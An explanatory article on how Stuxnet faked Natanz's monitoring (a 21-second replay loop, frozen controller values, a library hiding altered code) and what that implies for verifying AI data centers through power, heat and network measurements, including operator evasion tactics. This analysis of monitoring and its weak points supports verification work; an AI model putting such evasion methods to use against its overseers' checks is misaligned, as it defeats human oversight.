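# Stuxnet and the faking of several monitoring channels through one compromised system

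## What does it mean for several monitoring channels to share one control point?

Stuxnet is malicious software written to damage gas centrifuges at Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. The centrifuges spin a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed to separate out the isotope that reactors and weapons need. The earliest known sample dates from 2007, and the antivirus company VirusBlokAda found a later version in 2010. The control-system analyst Ralph Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack in *To Kill a Centrifuge* from the code and from intelligence on the plant's design. One of its two routines raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while feeding the plant's control program a looped 21-second recording of normal sensor values, so the control-room screens and the automatic alarms both indicated normal operation. How much damage it did remains unclear because there is no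 public information on how many controllers it infected.

Most large industrial sites have the same arrangement of sensors, controllers and screens, and data centers that run artificial intelligence have a different form of it. Researchers who study international agreements on AI have proposed that an outside party check what a data center is doing by measuring its power use, heat and network traffic. If all three measurements pass through equipment that one party can alter, they may be little better than one.

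A monitoring channel here means one kind of measurement used to judge what a site is doing, such as power, temperature or network traffic.

### From a sensor to a screen

A reading path is everything a measurement passes through between the physical quantity and the person or program that reads it. In a room full of computers, for example, a temperature sensor on the wall contains a component whose electrical resistance changes with heat. A converter turns the resulting voltage into a number. A controller compares the number with a target value and turns the cooling up or down. In industry, the controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors. The controller also sends the number to a database, which plant engineers call a data historian, and a screen in the control room displays it.

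A control point is any system on the path of a reading that can change the displayed value. An operator monitoring a room's temperature sees a number that has passed through several devices. A wrong calibration in the converter shifts every value it passes on, and a controller running an altered program can send any number at all while the room keeps heating up.

Monitoring channels also share a control point when their readings pass through the same system. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a typical supervisory system in which one control center collects the readings from all the field sites, logs and displays them, raises the alarms and produces the reports. The screen and the alarm may look like separate safeguards, but they use the same readings. The guide's description of building automation is closer to a data center.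 One such system may handle heating and cooling, fire protection, electricity, lighting and door access, and in the guide's example the temperature and humidity sensors both feed a single building controller. Someone who checks the temperature against the electricity use, and then against the door log, may be consulting one system three times.

The point where the monitoring paths merge determines where an engineer can check for faked readings. If the paths first merge in the display software, the engineer can compare the screen with the database or the controllers. If they merge in the controller, every later copy repeats what the controller sent, so the engineer has to check the physical equipment to learn anything new.

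### Why agreement can prove little

People have good reason to trust instruments that agree, because instruments mostly break in unrelated ways. A thermometer drifts with age, for example, while a power meter has a loose wire. Both could fail in the same hour with errors that happen to be consistent, but this is so unlikely that operators can ignore it. Plants install duplicate equipment for this reason, and this works against ordinary wear.

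Reliability engineers call this exception common cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen quote the definition in IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, which refers to events "causing concurrent failures of two or more separate channels". Analysts usually look for such causes among similar components. Risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) group components that have a high potential to fail from the same cause, and the members of a group usually share a task, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings. In the most common version of the method, the groups contain only duplicate components within one system.

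Judging whether components are independent by how alike they are works for accidents, because two valves from one factory can share a flaw, but it works poorly for deliberate deception. A thermometer and a power meter have different makers and tasks, so an analyst using this method will treat them as independent even though one controller handles both readings. NIST warns that the considerable redundancy usually built into supervisory systems may not be enough against a malicious attack. Its list of incidents that plants should prepare for includes an intruder sending false information to control-room staff to disguise unauthorized changes.

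A small calculation shows how much a shared control point costs. Suppose that a site has three monitoring channels, and that somebody with something to hide has a 10% chance of faking any one of them unnoticed. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. If the three channels are truly independent, the deceiver has to succeed three times over, and the chance is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

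Now suppose that all three readings pass through one controller, and that the deceiver has a 5% chance of taking it over. With the controller in hand, all three channels come along at once. Without it, which happens 95% of the time, the deceiver must fake them one by one as before. The total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1%.

That is about fifty times the figure for independent channels, and almost all of it comes from the controller. Adding channels barely helps, as the table shows.

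| Number of channels | Chance that all are faked, if independent | Chance that all are faked, with a shared control point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

The right-hand column can never fall below 5%, however many sensors the site buys. Taking a channel off the shared path does help. If two channels still run through the controller and the third reaches its reader by a separate route, a deceiver who has taken over the controller must also fake the third. The chance that all three are faked is then 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.6%. Making the controller five times harder to take over, with all three channels left on it, would lower the chance only to about 1.1%.

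The example makes deception look easier than it is by assuming that whoever holds the controller can invent three sets of readings that look right, together and over time, which takes skill. But it also treats each weakness as a matter of luck, which underestimates a deceiver who can choose where to attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about whole inspection systems, noting that a party that wants to avoid detection will target the part least likely to catch it, so the chance of detection for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part.

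### Outsider against operator, operator against verifier

At Natanz, an outsider deceived the operator, the party that runs the site. The false readings first reached the control-room staff, who wanted to know the truth. Under an agreement on AI, the operator would instead be the possible deceiver. The operator of a data center would declare what its machines are doing, and an outside verifier would check whether the declaration is true. Baker and colleagues call these parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms they borrow from computer security. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes that one party is actively trying to hide something.

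The attack was hard for an outsider to carry out. According to Langner, somebody had to install the early version of Stuxnet by hand, most likely on an engineer's laptop, or pass it along in an infected configuration file on a USB stick. The pressure attack was so closely tailored to the plant that a change in the plant's configuration could have made the attack useless or, at worst, crashed the controller and given the attackers away. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group.

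An operator that wants to deceive a verifier faces none of these difficulties. It owns the building, chose the controllers, holds the passwords and orders every configuration change. It can also rehearse on its own equipment for months before an inspector arrives. Sensors, firmware and software whose reports the operator can alter are called host-controlled instrumentation. For these, the 5% in the example is wrong, because the chance that the operator controls its own controller is close to 100%.

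Agreement between channels is weaker evidence when they share a control point. Suppose a verifier initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a site is hiding something, and all three channels then give normal readings, as they always would at an honest site. If the channels are independent, with the odds used above, the verifier's estimate should drop to about 0.01%. If they share a control point that a deceiver has a 5% chance of holding, it should drop to about 0.6%. If the operator certainly holds the control point and can fake all three channels, it should stay at 10%, because a site that was hiding something would have produced the same readings.

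A verifier has some advantages too. It expects deceit, whereas the staff at Natanz had no particular reason to. Centrifuges had been breaking there from the start, and the staff's screens routinely marked the failed ones with grey dots. A verifier can also ask to install its own instruments, but the operator must consent, and an operator with secrets will worry that foreign sensors could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that both sides examine the devices beforehand.

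A longer deception is also harder for the operator to keep up. Langner describes the later Stuxnet attack, on rotor speeds, as running about once a month for fifteen to fifty minutes. The violations that concern AI researchers last far longer. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and an operator hiding it would have to keep up the deception that whole time, through equipment faults, repairs and hot weather.

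### What a verifier would measure at an AI data center

An AI data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of specialized chips that do the arithmetic behind AI models. The chips sit in servers, individual computers that usually hold several AI chips each. The servers stand in racks, tall frames that also distribute electricity. Cables and switches connect chips within a server, servers within a rack, and racks across the hall, because a large training run spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Most of the remaining space holds power and cooling equipment. Baker and colleagues use "data center" for the facility and "cluster" for the computing equipment inside it. One facility can house several clusters, so a declared building could contain an undeclared cluster.

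For a verifier trying to detect covert compute, meaning computation that the operator runs and does not declare, physical traces look more promising than software. Computation on this scale uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and the chips must exchange data to work together. The verifier cannot simply read the software, because the code, data and models are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and the operator could show it a different program from the one that ran.

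A verifier can learn something slightly different from each trace. Wasil and colleagues argue that a verifier with a reasonably accurate figure for the energy reaching a site can estimate how many operations the site performed, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations. They consider heat useful because it is hard to hide and because infrared cameras can detect it from above, which may reveal an undeclared data center. Baker and colleagues would measure power closer to the chips, using off-chip sensors that are separate from the monitored chip and its software. If the chips draw more power than the declared work requires, or if that work seems to take needlessly long, some of the computing is missing from the declaration.

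Network traffic shows how the chips are working together. Baker and colleagues propose devices that record a random sample of the data passing between racks, between servers or possibly between individual chips, so that a verifier can compare it with what the declared job should produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) mentions joint monitoring of traffic entering and leaving the building as a way to make it harder to improperly move a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

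The case for using several methods together depends on the methods having different faults. Wasil and colleagues compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, where the solid part of one slice covers the holes in the next. Baker and colleagues count network taps and analog sensors as two of six verification layers that they call largely independent. Both claims depend on how the readings reach the verifier. Baker and colleagues propose using devices from suppliers the verifier trusts, in tamper-evident enclosures, rather than the operator's own meters. If a verifier instead accepted, for convenience, the figures the site already collects for its own management, the methods could share a fault and all fail together.

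### Falsified readings and shaped signals

A separate reading path helps protect a verifier against falsified readings but does little against another kind of deception. A reading is falsified when it differs from the true physical quantity, as when servers draw ten megawatts and the record shows six. Stuxnet's replayed sensor values were falsified readings, and so would be the output of a meter whose calibration the operator had secretly changed. The remedy is to guard the path by sealing the instrument, protecting its data on the way out, or using an instrument the operator cannot reach.

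A shaped signal is a true reading of a physical quantity that the operator has deliberately made look innocent. The instruments work and nobody has altered the data. Wasil and colleagues give examples in their list of evasion techniques. An operator could put a data center inside a power plant, where it can use electricity that never crosses the public grid, so accurate grid data would miss it. The operator could also pump the waste heat into a large body of water. An infrared camera overhead would then correctly record a cool roof, and sealing the camera against tampering would not help.

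The two methods also differ in how hard it is to hide large amounts of power. Once an operator can rewrite a number, hiding fifty megawatts takes no more effort than hiding five. Shaping a signal requires physical changes, which limits what the operator can do. An operator can always add consumption, for instance by running pointless calculations so that busy and idle periods look alike, but can reduce it only by computing less or using more efficient machines. The heat also has to be removed, which takes equipment such as a pipe to a lake. A verifier with a trustworthy meter on every supply cable would therefore know how much power was used, but would still have to find out what it was used for.

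## How did Stuxnet falsify the readings at Natanz?

Stuxnet's two attacks, on gas pressure and on rotor speed, targeted different controllers and hid themselves in different ways. Only the attack on gas pressure used the looped recording, though popular accounts often attribute it to both.

### The equipment the attacks needed

A gas centrifuge contains a tall rotor that spins in a near vacuum. Iran's IR-1 model normally turns at 63,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). According to Langner, raising either the rotor's speed or the gas pressure increases the pressure on the rotor wall, which strains the rotor.

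One centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers at Natanz piped 164 centrifuges together into a cascade of 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, the feed stage. Enriched gas (the product) moved towards one end of the cascade and depleted gas (the tails) towards the other.

The cascade protection system allowed production to continue while centrifuges broke. Each centrifuge has three fast valves that close when a vibration sensor detects a problem, isolating the machine from its neighbors. If several machines in one stage are isolated, the gas pressure there rises, so each stage also has a pressure sensor, an exhaust valve and a small pressure controller. When the pressure passes a set limit, the controller opens the valve and releases gas into a dump system. A Siemens S7-417, a large industrial controller that can serve six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, supervises the system.

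A separate drive system sets the centrifuges' speeds. Each centrifuge has its own motor, whose speed follows the frequency of the current from a programmable power supply called a frequency converter. A smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, sends commands to the converters of one cascade. In normal running nobody needs to adjust the speed, because the converter holds the value it was given.

### Twenty-one seconds of recorded inputs

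The attack on gas pressure depended on how these controllers read their inputs. The program on a controller usually reads a copy of the sensor signals in memory, called the process image, instead of reading the wires directly. In the cycle Langner described in 2010, the controller sends the program's latest commands to the equipment, copies the incoming signals into the process image, runs the program and starts again. Without the copy, a signal could change halfway through a calculation, and two parts of the program would be working with different pressures.

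The controller normally makes these copies automatically. On the S7-400 series, which includes the S7-417, a programmer can switch this off and write code to make the copies instead. Programs can also overwrite the memory that holds the inputs. Langner stresses that Stuxnet used legitimate product features at this level, and a manufacturer cannot remove a feature as quickly as it can patch a flaw.

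When Stuxnet infected a controller, it turned off the automatic copying of signals to and from the process image, the memory that the legitimate program reads and writes. Its own code then carried every signal between the wires and that program. Most of the time it passed the signals along unchanged, and the plant ran as before. During an attack, it filled the process image with recorded values.

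In 2013 the security company Symantec announced that it had obtained the earliest version of Stuxnet then known. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by its analysts McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the code took 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart. Langner's *Code complexity* (2010) had described a recording that lasted up to 15 seconds and covered up to 984 inputs, which matches the number of centrifuges in six cascades. Langner later also gave the length as 21 seconds.

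The legitimate program kept running throughout the attack. It received the looped readings and calculated the right commands for a healthy plant, but the attack code no longer passed those commands to the valves. The screens and alarm software took their values from the same controller, so they also showed a healthy plant. Symantec found that the code blocked attempts to change the valves during an attack, so staff who became suspicious could not have intervened from the control room.

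Stuxnet copied the inputs together, so the attackers did not have to invent values that were consistent with one another. The recorded values agreed because they had all been true at the same moment. Comparing one sensor with another would not have revealed the deception, because the readings were genuine but old.

A loop this short can pass for live data only if little was happening when the code recorded it. McDonald and colleagues found that the code waited until the valves had kept their positions for 300 snapshots in a row and most of the pressures were within an expected range. Every cascade had to be either out of service or at least three days into a run, and either at least one had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them together for more than 297. A few of the auxiliary valves, which control the flow into and out of whole stages, also had to have opened in the previous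 two days, presumably because a plant with so many failing machines routinely opened some of them. The wait could last about 30 days.

The code moved through eight steps, which programmers call states. The table follows McDonald and colleagues' account.

| State | What the code did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Waited for steady operation |
| 1 | Recorded the inputs for 21 seconds |
| 2 | Began the replay and closed the valves of most centrifuges |
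| 3 | Opened valves at the end of one cascade to obtain a low pressure reading |
| 4 | Waited for the pressure to rise, for up to about two hours |
| 5 | Opened most of the auxiliary valves and waited about three minutes |
| 6 | Went on replaying and blocked all changes for about seven minutes |
| 7 | Reset itself and returned to state 0 |

An attack that ran to its time limits would have lasted about two and a quarter hours and replayed the same 21 seconds of readings about 380 times. Anyone who compared stretches of stored data closely enough could in principle have noticed the repetition.

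Some false values came from outside the loop. In state 2 the code stored the normal operating pressure for later use, and in state 3 it got a low reading by opening valves in one cascade. If it had failed to get a proper normal pressure, it skipped state 3 and used values already written into the code.

While it showed false readings, the code shut off 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked. It left the 24 machines of the feed stage open and closed every machine in the two stages at either end, so gas kept flowing in and had no easy way out. State 4 ended when a sensor near the feed stage showed more than five times the expected pressure, or when time ran out. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) estimates that a fivefold rise would raise the pressure at the rotor wall of an IR-1 from its normal level of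 perhaps 20 to 30 torr to between 100 and 150 torr (atmospheric pressure is 760). The uranium gas turns solid at about 130 torr at room temperature, so solid material could settle on the rotor and throw it off balance.

Analysts disagree about whether the attackers wanted to destroy hundreds of centrifuges at once. Langner thinks they did not, because that would have prompted an investigation, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly easily. In his reading, the code monitored pressures and centrifuge condition closely so that it could stop the attack before then. The rotors would then wear out early, though not necessarily during the attack, and such failures would not have stood out at Natanz.

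### The pressure controllers and their calibration

Stuxnet fed looped readings to the S7-417, but these did not reach the separate pressure controllers that operated the exhaust valves. Each stage had its own controller, which received its signals directly from the pressure sensors. As the true pressure rose, the controllers would have opened the valves and released the gas.

Langner infers that the attackers changed the calibration of the sensors. A pressure sensor's electrical signal does not correspond perfectly to the pressure, so engineers tell the pressure controller which pressure each signal represents, and it corrects its readings. If malicious code on the S7-417 overwrote this correction, the pressure controller could treat any signal as normal pressure and would never open the valve. The same would apply to six further sensors on the lines that carried gas into and out of the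 cascade. Without the false calibration, those sensors would have shown dangerously high pressure on the feed side and dangerously low pressure on the other lines, which would have closed the main feed valves automatically and set off an alarm.

Langner marks this as an assumption with "some uncertainty left", since the code may instead have ordered the exhaust valves to stay shut. Some details in the Symantec analysis favor that alternative. In state 5 the code opened most of the auxiliary valves, and the Institute for Science and International Security thinks that most of these could be the valves of the dump line. If so, the code could operate the exhaust valves itself and may not have needed a false calibration to keep them closed. The code also needed a true pressure reading to know when to leave state 4, and it could not have got one from a pressure controller that reported every signal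 as normal. McDonald and colleagues do not mention calibration. None of this rules out Langner's account, because the code could have read some sensors by another route, but the account should be treated only as a plausible reconstruction.

The pressure controllers had their own sensors and control logic, so they looked like a check on the S7-417. But an attacker who controlled the S7-417 could change their settings or move their valves over a data link. Langner lists this access to the small controllers among the major surprises of his analysis. An instrument with its own sensor still shares a control point with the rest of the plant if another machine can rewrite its configuration.

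### Rotor speeds that stopped updating

The later attack, which Langner dates to 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead of interfering with the valves. The code on the S7-315 raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 rpm for fifteen minutes, including the time needed to speed up. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 rpm, almost a standstill, and brought them back up, taking fifty minutes in all. The IR-1 runs above certain critical speeds at which the rotor vibrates and may break, so slowing it down and speeding it up again takes it through those speeds twice.

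The Symantec dossier of 2011 gives the same figures as frequencies of 1,410 hertz, then 2 hertz, then 1,064 hertz. Multiplying each by 60 converts it to rpm. The code first monitored the converters for about 13 days to confirm that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It then attacked roughly every 27 days, alternating between the fast and slow sequences. Albright, Brannan and Walrond thought this attack might explain why Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 (*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, 2010).

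While Stuxnet sent its own commands to the converters, it suspended the S7-315 controller's normal program for up to fifty minutes at a time. Langner calls the belief that this attack played back recorded sensor values the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Only the attack on gas pressure used the 21-second loop, which in that form would not have worked on the smaller S7-315.

Suspending the controller's normal program was enough to hide the change in rotor speed. Monitoring software reads the speed from the controller's memory, not from the converters, and the normal program has to refresh that value with new readings. Once the program stopped, the memory kept the last speed from before the attack, and any screen connected to it would have gone on showing 63,000 rpm. Langner adds in *How to Hijack a Controller* that the code passed the converters' readings to the normal program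 unaltered, because a halted program could not react to them.

Stale values would have been a poor disguise for gas pressure, which varies and which staff watch closely. They were good enough for rotor speed, which is constant in normal operation, so engineers expect a display that never changes. Unlike the replay, however, this method stopped the program for most of an hour, which leaves traces. Langner thinks experienced engineers would sooner or later have found them with ordinary diagnostic tools, provided they had some reason to suspect the rotor speeds.

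Symantec's analysts write that Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and, during the sabotage, played them back to WinCC, Siemens's monitoring software, through a Windows library it had infected. Langner does not mention this and attributes the normal display entirely to the values left in the controller's memory. Both accounts could be true, since they concern different machines, and either one would put the same steady speed on the screen. An investigator who cleaned the Windows computer would still not see the true speeds if the controller's own memory was out of date. It is unclear whether anybody at Natanz watched the speeds in WinCC. Langner found no WinCC screen in photographs and video of the control rooms, though there may have been panels elsewhere in the plant.

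The code also seems to have tried to silence the converters' own warnings. Symantec lists the settings that the code changed on one of the two makes of converter it targeted. The code set dozens of these to zero, including some that seem to control the response to overheating, stalled motors and speeds outside set limits. But Symantec warns that its descriptions of the settings may be inaccurate and that some clearly are.

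### The program that engineers could inspect

The plant's engineers could also check what a controller was doing by reading its program. They did this on Windows computers, often laptops, through a Siemens software library that handles all traffic with the controller. Stuxnet replaced the library with its own version. According to Symantec, that version passed calls to 93 of the original's 109 functions straight through and intercepted the other 16. If an engineer requested a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the library returned a clean copy. If the engineer requested a list of everything on the controller, the library left out Stuxnet's own parts.

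Stuxnet also falsified what the engineer's computer showed of the controller's program. The controller held the altered program in plain form, and Symantec notes that anyone examining it from an uninfected computer could have recognized the infection. The earlier version of Stuxnet intercepted fewer functions but otherwise worked in much the same way, so checking the program from the usual laptop would have revealed neither attack.

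| Attack | What it falsified | Method | Control point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pressure | Inputs to the screens, alarms and protection program | Loop of 21 one-second snapshots, plus separately stored pressure values | S7-417 controller |
| Gas pressure | Pressure as read by the exhaust-valve controllers | False calibration, as Langner infers | Pressure controllers, reached through the S7-417 |
| Gas pressure | Pressure on the lines into and out of the cascade | False calibration, by the same inference | Pressure controllers, reached through the S7-417 |
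| Rotor speed | Speed stored for any screen | Normal program suspended, leaving old values in memory | S7-315 controller |
| Rotor speed | Speed sent to WinCC, if Symantec is right | Playback of earlier frequencies | Library on a Windows computer |
| Rotor speed | Converters' own warnings, probably | Settings changed to zero | Converters, reached through the S7-315 |
| Both | The controller's program | Clean copy returned in place of the altered one | Library on the engineer's computer |

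### Could the S7-417 code have worked?

For two years, analysts argued about the attack on gas pressure using an incomplete copy of the malware. The versions found in 2010 still contained the S7-417 code but did not run it. Symantec's analysts showed that one function was missing from the Windows part of the malware, so Stuxnet never created a data block the attack needed and never made the change to the controller's main program that would have started the attack. They also found leftover test code and cases the programmers had not handled, and concluded that the routine appeared unfinished.

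Langner disagreed in 2011 with the view that the attackers had deliberately disabled the code. He suggested that the missing block might belong to the plant's own software and so already have been in place at Natanz. He expected a few minor errors in a program of about 12,000 lines written under time pressure, and thought the unused parts could have come from ready-made tools. In his laboratory, he had also seen the infected library search controllers for another of the attack's data blocks, which would make little sense if nobody had ever loaded the attack onto a controller. He said nobody knew whether the code had run at Natanz.

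The version that Symantec obtained in 2013 contained the missing function. This was the 2007 sample, which someone had submitted to a public malware-scanning service. Its creators had programmed it to stop spreading in July 2009. Its Windows component read the plant's labels for its valves and sensors, checked them against the layout expected at Natanz, picked six of a possible 18 cascades and built the block of data from the results. Symantec now described the S7-417 code in this version as fully operational.

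Symantec was right that the code in the 2010 versions could not run, and Langner accepted this in his later analysis. But the code was left over from a finished weapon, which fits Langner's view that its programmers had been serious. He guessed wrong about the missing block, which Stuxnet created itself.

The complete code also changed the estimate of how long an attack lasted. Symantec had described an attack phase of about seven minutes based on the incomplete copy, but the 2013 version could hold the valves closed for about two hours before those final minutes began. The false readings therefore had to stay convincing for far longer than analysts had first thought.

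The attackers started with the elaborate attack, which fed the controllers a consistent false picture of the plant. About two years later they settled for the crude attack on rotor speed, which stopped the controllers from updating the picture at all. Langner had at one point assumed the reverse order.

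## What at Natanz could Stuxnet not falsify, and did it help?

Stuxnet could falsify only what passed through the machines it had infected, which were the controllers and the Windows computers that engineers used to program them. It could not hide a broken centrifuge, the noise in the hall or the odd behavior of an infected computer. It also could not alter the footage from the cameras at the doors, which belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations nuclear watchdog.

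| Evidence | Who could observe it | When | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken centrifuges | Plant technicians, then IAEA inspectors | Always, with an unusual number from late 2009 | Machines were failing |
| Rotor noise | Anyone in the hall without ear protection | For up to fifty minutes, about once a month | Speeds were changing |
| Camera footage and centrifuge counts | IAEA inspectors, then readers of their reports | Footage on later review, counts about every three months | How many machines left the plant and which cascades stood idle |
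| Infected Windows computers | Their users, then antivirus companies | From mid-2009, explained from June 2010 | The malware itself |

### Broken machines and a changing noise

The attack on rotor speed left the cascade protection system alone, so the control-room screens would have correctly marked a cracked machine as failed. If many rotors had cracked together, Langner writes, the system would eventually have dumped the gas, leaving the staff to wonder why so many machines had broken at once. These accurate failure reports did not contradict the false speed readings, because an IR-1 could easily break at its normal speed.

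Engineers could also have taken the broken machines apart. Langner is unsure whether they would have learned enough from this, because the attack strained the rotors in two different ways.

The noise was the only sign that followed the rotors' speed directly. Langner thinks that experienced staff could have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets, though he doesn't claim that anyone did. If the plant monitored its drives with Siemens's WinCC software, Stuxnet would have used it to attack up to six cascades at once, which would have been easier to hear. But Albright and colleagues thought that the rotors might slow much less than the code ordered, by under 200 hertz from a normal 1,064, before the attack ended. A hum that followed the rotors would then have dropped in pitch by less than 20%. Somebody also had to be in the hall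 during the slowdown, which lasted fifty minutes and came about once every two months.

### What the IAEA recorded

To catch nuclear cheating, the IAEA had cameras at each of the plant's entrances, under an agreement with Iran, and inspectors later examined every item that had passed through. Zetter (2011), in *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet, the Most Menacing Malware in History*, writes that workers had to line up each centrifuge they removed so inspectors could check that nobody was smuggling out radioactive material.

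The footage showed workers hauling away crate after crate of broken equipment. Warrick reports in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that Iran dismantled more than 10% of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges in the six months from late 2009, and that two European diplomats with access to the IAEA's files put the number at 900 to 1,000. Zetter reports later estimates of 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months, and says Iran normally replaced up to 10% a year, or about 800 machines. On the diplomats' figure, the plant was losing machines at a little over twice its usual rate. The losses surprised the inspectors, but an unreliable centrifuge model could have failed at that rate for six months without sabotage.

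The inspectors also counted centrifuges, but could tell very little from the totals. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) records that on 2 November Iran was feeding gas into 3,936 centrifuges and had installed another 4,756, for a total of 8,692. The IAEA's February 2010 report of the same name gives 8,610 installed on 29 January, only 82 fewer, with 3,772 receiving gas.

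The trouble was visible only in the breakdown by unit, or module, each a group of 18 cascades. Most of the losses seem to have been in unit A26. The table is based on Albright and colleagues' compilation of the IAEA reports.

| Date | A26 cascades receiving gas | Under vacuum without gas | Out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
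| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 cascades out of service in January held 1,804 centrifuges. The IAEA wrote only that Iran had disconnected "a number of" them, and it still counted all 1,804 as installed. The Institute for Science and International Security, analyzing the January figures, left out those cascades and one that Iran was taking apart, and got a total of 6,724 for the same hall in the same week.

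Iranian officials told the IAEA that they were replacing machines that had been idle for several months and needed refurbishing. The counts fit this explanation, because 12 of the A26 cascades were already without gas in November. But the counts do not show why Iran had stopped feeding those cascades, and the inspectors who examined the removed machines could not determine why they had failed.

The plant's reported output, by contrast, rose while A26 was failing. The IAEA verified that Iran produced 969 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride between November 2008 and November 2009, or about 80 kg a month. Over the next ten weeks, Iran estimated its production at 257 kg, or about 115 kg a month. Warrick quotes a diplomat who said the plant's managers were determined that the IAEA's reports would not show a drop, and they worked frantically to replace each machine they removed. The production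 figures may have been accurate, but they made the plant look healthier than it was.

### How researchers found the malware

No antivirus company understood the 2007 sample of Stuxnet when somebody submitted it to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. Langner says the file looked much like an ordinary or, at worst, pirated Siemens software project. The later version could spread by itself through networks and USB sticks, using previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates. The flaws and certificates made it better at reaching its target but much easier to recognize as malicious.

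The first known complaint came about a year before anyone identified the malware. According to a book extract in Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014), a control engineer at a company called Neda posted on a Siemens user forum on 22 July, about two weeks after Stuxnet struck the company. The year appears to be 2009, since Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) dates two of the first infections to 7 July 2009. Every computer at Neda was giving the same error about a library file in Step 7, the Siemens programming software in which Stuxnet replaced a library. The engineer noticed that the problem occurred when files were copied on a flash drive but not on a CD or DVD, and he correctly suspected a virus.

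In June 2010 somebody asked VirusBlokAda, a small company in Belarus, to find out why several computers in Iran kept crashing and rebooting. According to Zetter, its researchers found a handful of malicious files on one of the computers. The company published a report on 17 June. Microsoft warned its customers about one of the Windows flaws the malware used a month later, and Siemens then said it was looking into reports of infected monitoring systems. Symantec reported on 6 August that Stuxnet could place hidden code on industrial controllers. By the end of September it estimated that the malware had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran.

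Accounts differ on how Stuxnet spread to so many computers. American officials told the journalist Sanger (2012, *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*) that a programming error had let it escape from the plant. But each copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had infected, and Falliere and colleagues used these records to trace 12,000 infections back to five organizations with a presence in Iran. Warrick reports that these were companies with no direct ties to the nuclear program. If they are right, Stuxnet was spreading through these companies before it reached Natanz, and someone was likely to find it even if it never got out of the plant.

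The researchers did all this from the code, without a reading from any centrifuge. In late 2010 Langner wrote that a full analysis was possible without going near the control cabinets at Natanz. In December 2010 Albright and colleagues compared the code with the IAEA's centrifuge counts and suggested that Stuxnet might explain the loss of about 1,000 machines. Inspectors had seen workers carrying those machines out eleven months earlier.

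### Did Stuxnet break the machines?

Albright and colleagues' main evidence that Stuxnet targeted the IR-1 is the frequencies in its code. After an attack, the code returned the motors to 1,064 hertz. A government official had separately told the Institute in 2008 that this was the IR-1's normal frequency. The attack's upper limit of 1,410 hertz would have spun the rotor wall at 443 meters per second, and the aluminum rotor can withstand only about 440 to 450.

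They also listed reasons for doubt. They could not confirm that the plant used the makes of frequency converter the code looked for. At the code's rate of acceleration, a rotor starting at 1,064 hertz would have reached only about 1,381 hertz in fifteen minutes, though this might still have been enough to break it. Safety systems outside Stuxnet's control might have saved some machines. Poor manufacturing was another possible cause, since A26 was newer than A24, which ran fairly well throughout. But it would not explain why the A26 machines took so long to fail. Langner agrees that the problems in the 2009 reports could have had a completely different cause.

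At the end of 2010, Langner thought that Stuxnet had damaged many more than 984 centrifuges and that the next IAEA inspection would settle the matter. The IAEA (2010) had counted 54 installed cascades in November, 29 of them receiving gas. In February, the IAEA (2011) counted 53 installed cascades, 31 of them receiving gas, so there was no sign of a wider collapse. But these counts don't show whether a machine had run for a year or was installed the week before.

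Enrichment recovered quickly by most measures. The Institute for Science and International Security (2010) reported that 4,816 centrifuges were receiving gas in early November 2010, up from 3,772 in late August, and that production had reached about 133 kg a month. Iran then stopped enrichment for up to six days in mid-November without giving a reason, possibly to repair damage or clear the malware. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the institute later called the effect of the attack "significant" but accepted that it had not stopped Iran from stockpiling uranium.

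Others saw even less effect. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage is circumstantial and inconclusive, and that the attack may have benefited Iran overall. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay, who thinks the attack caused at best a temporary slowdown.

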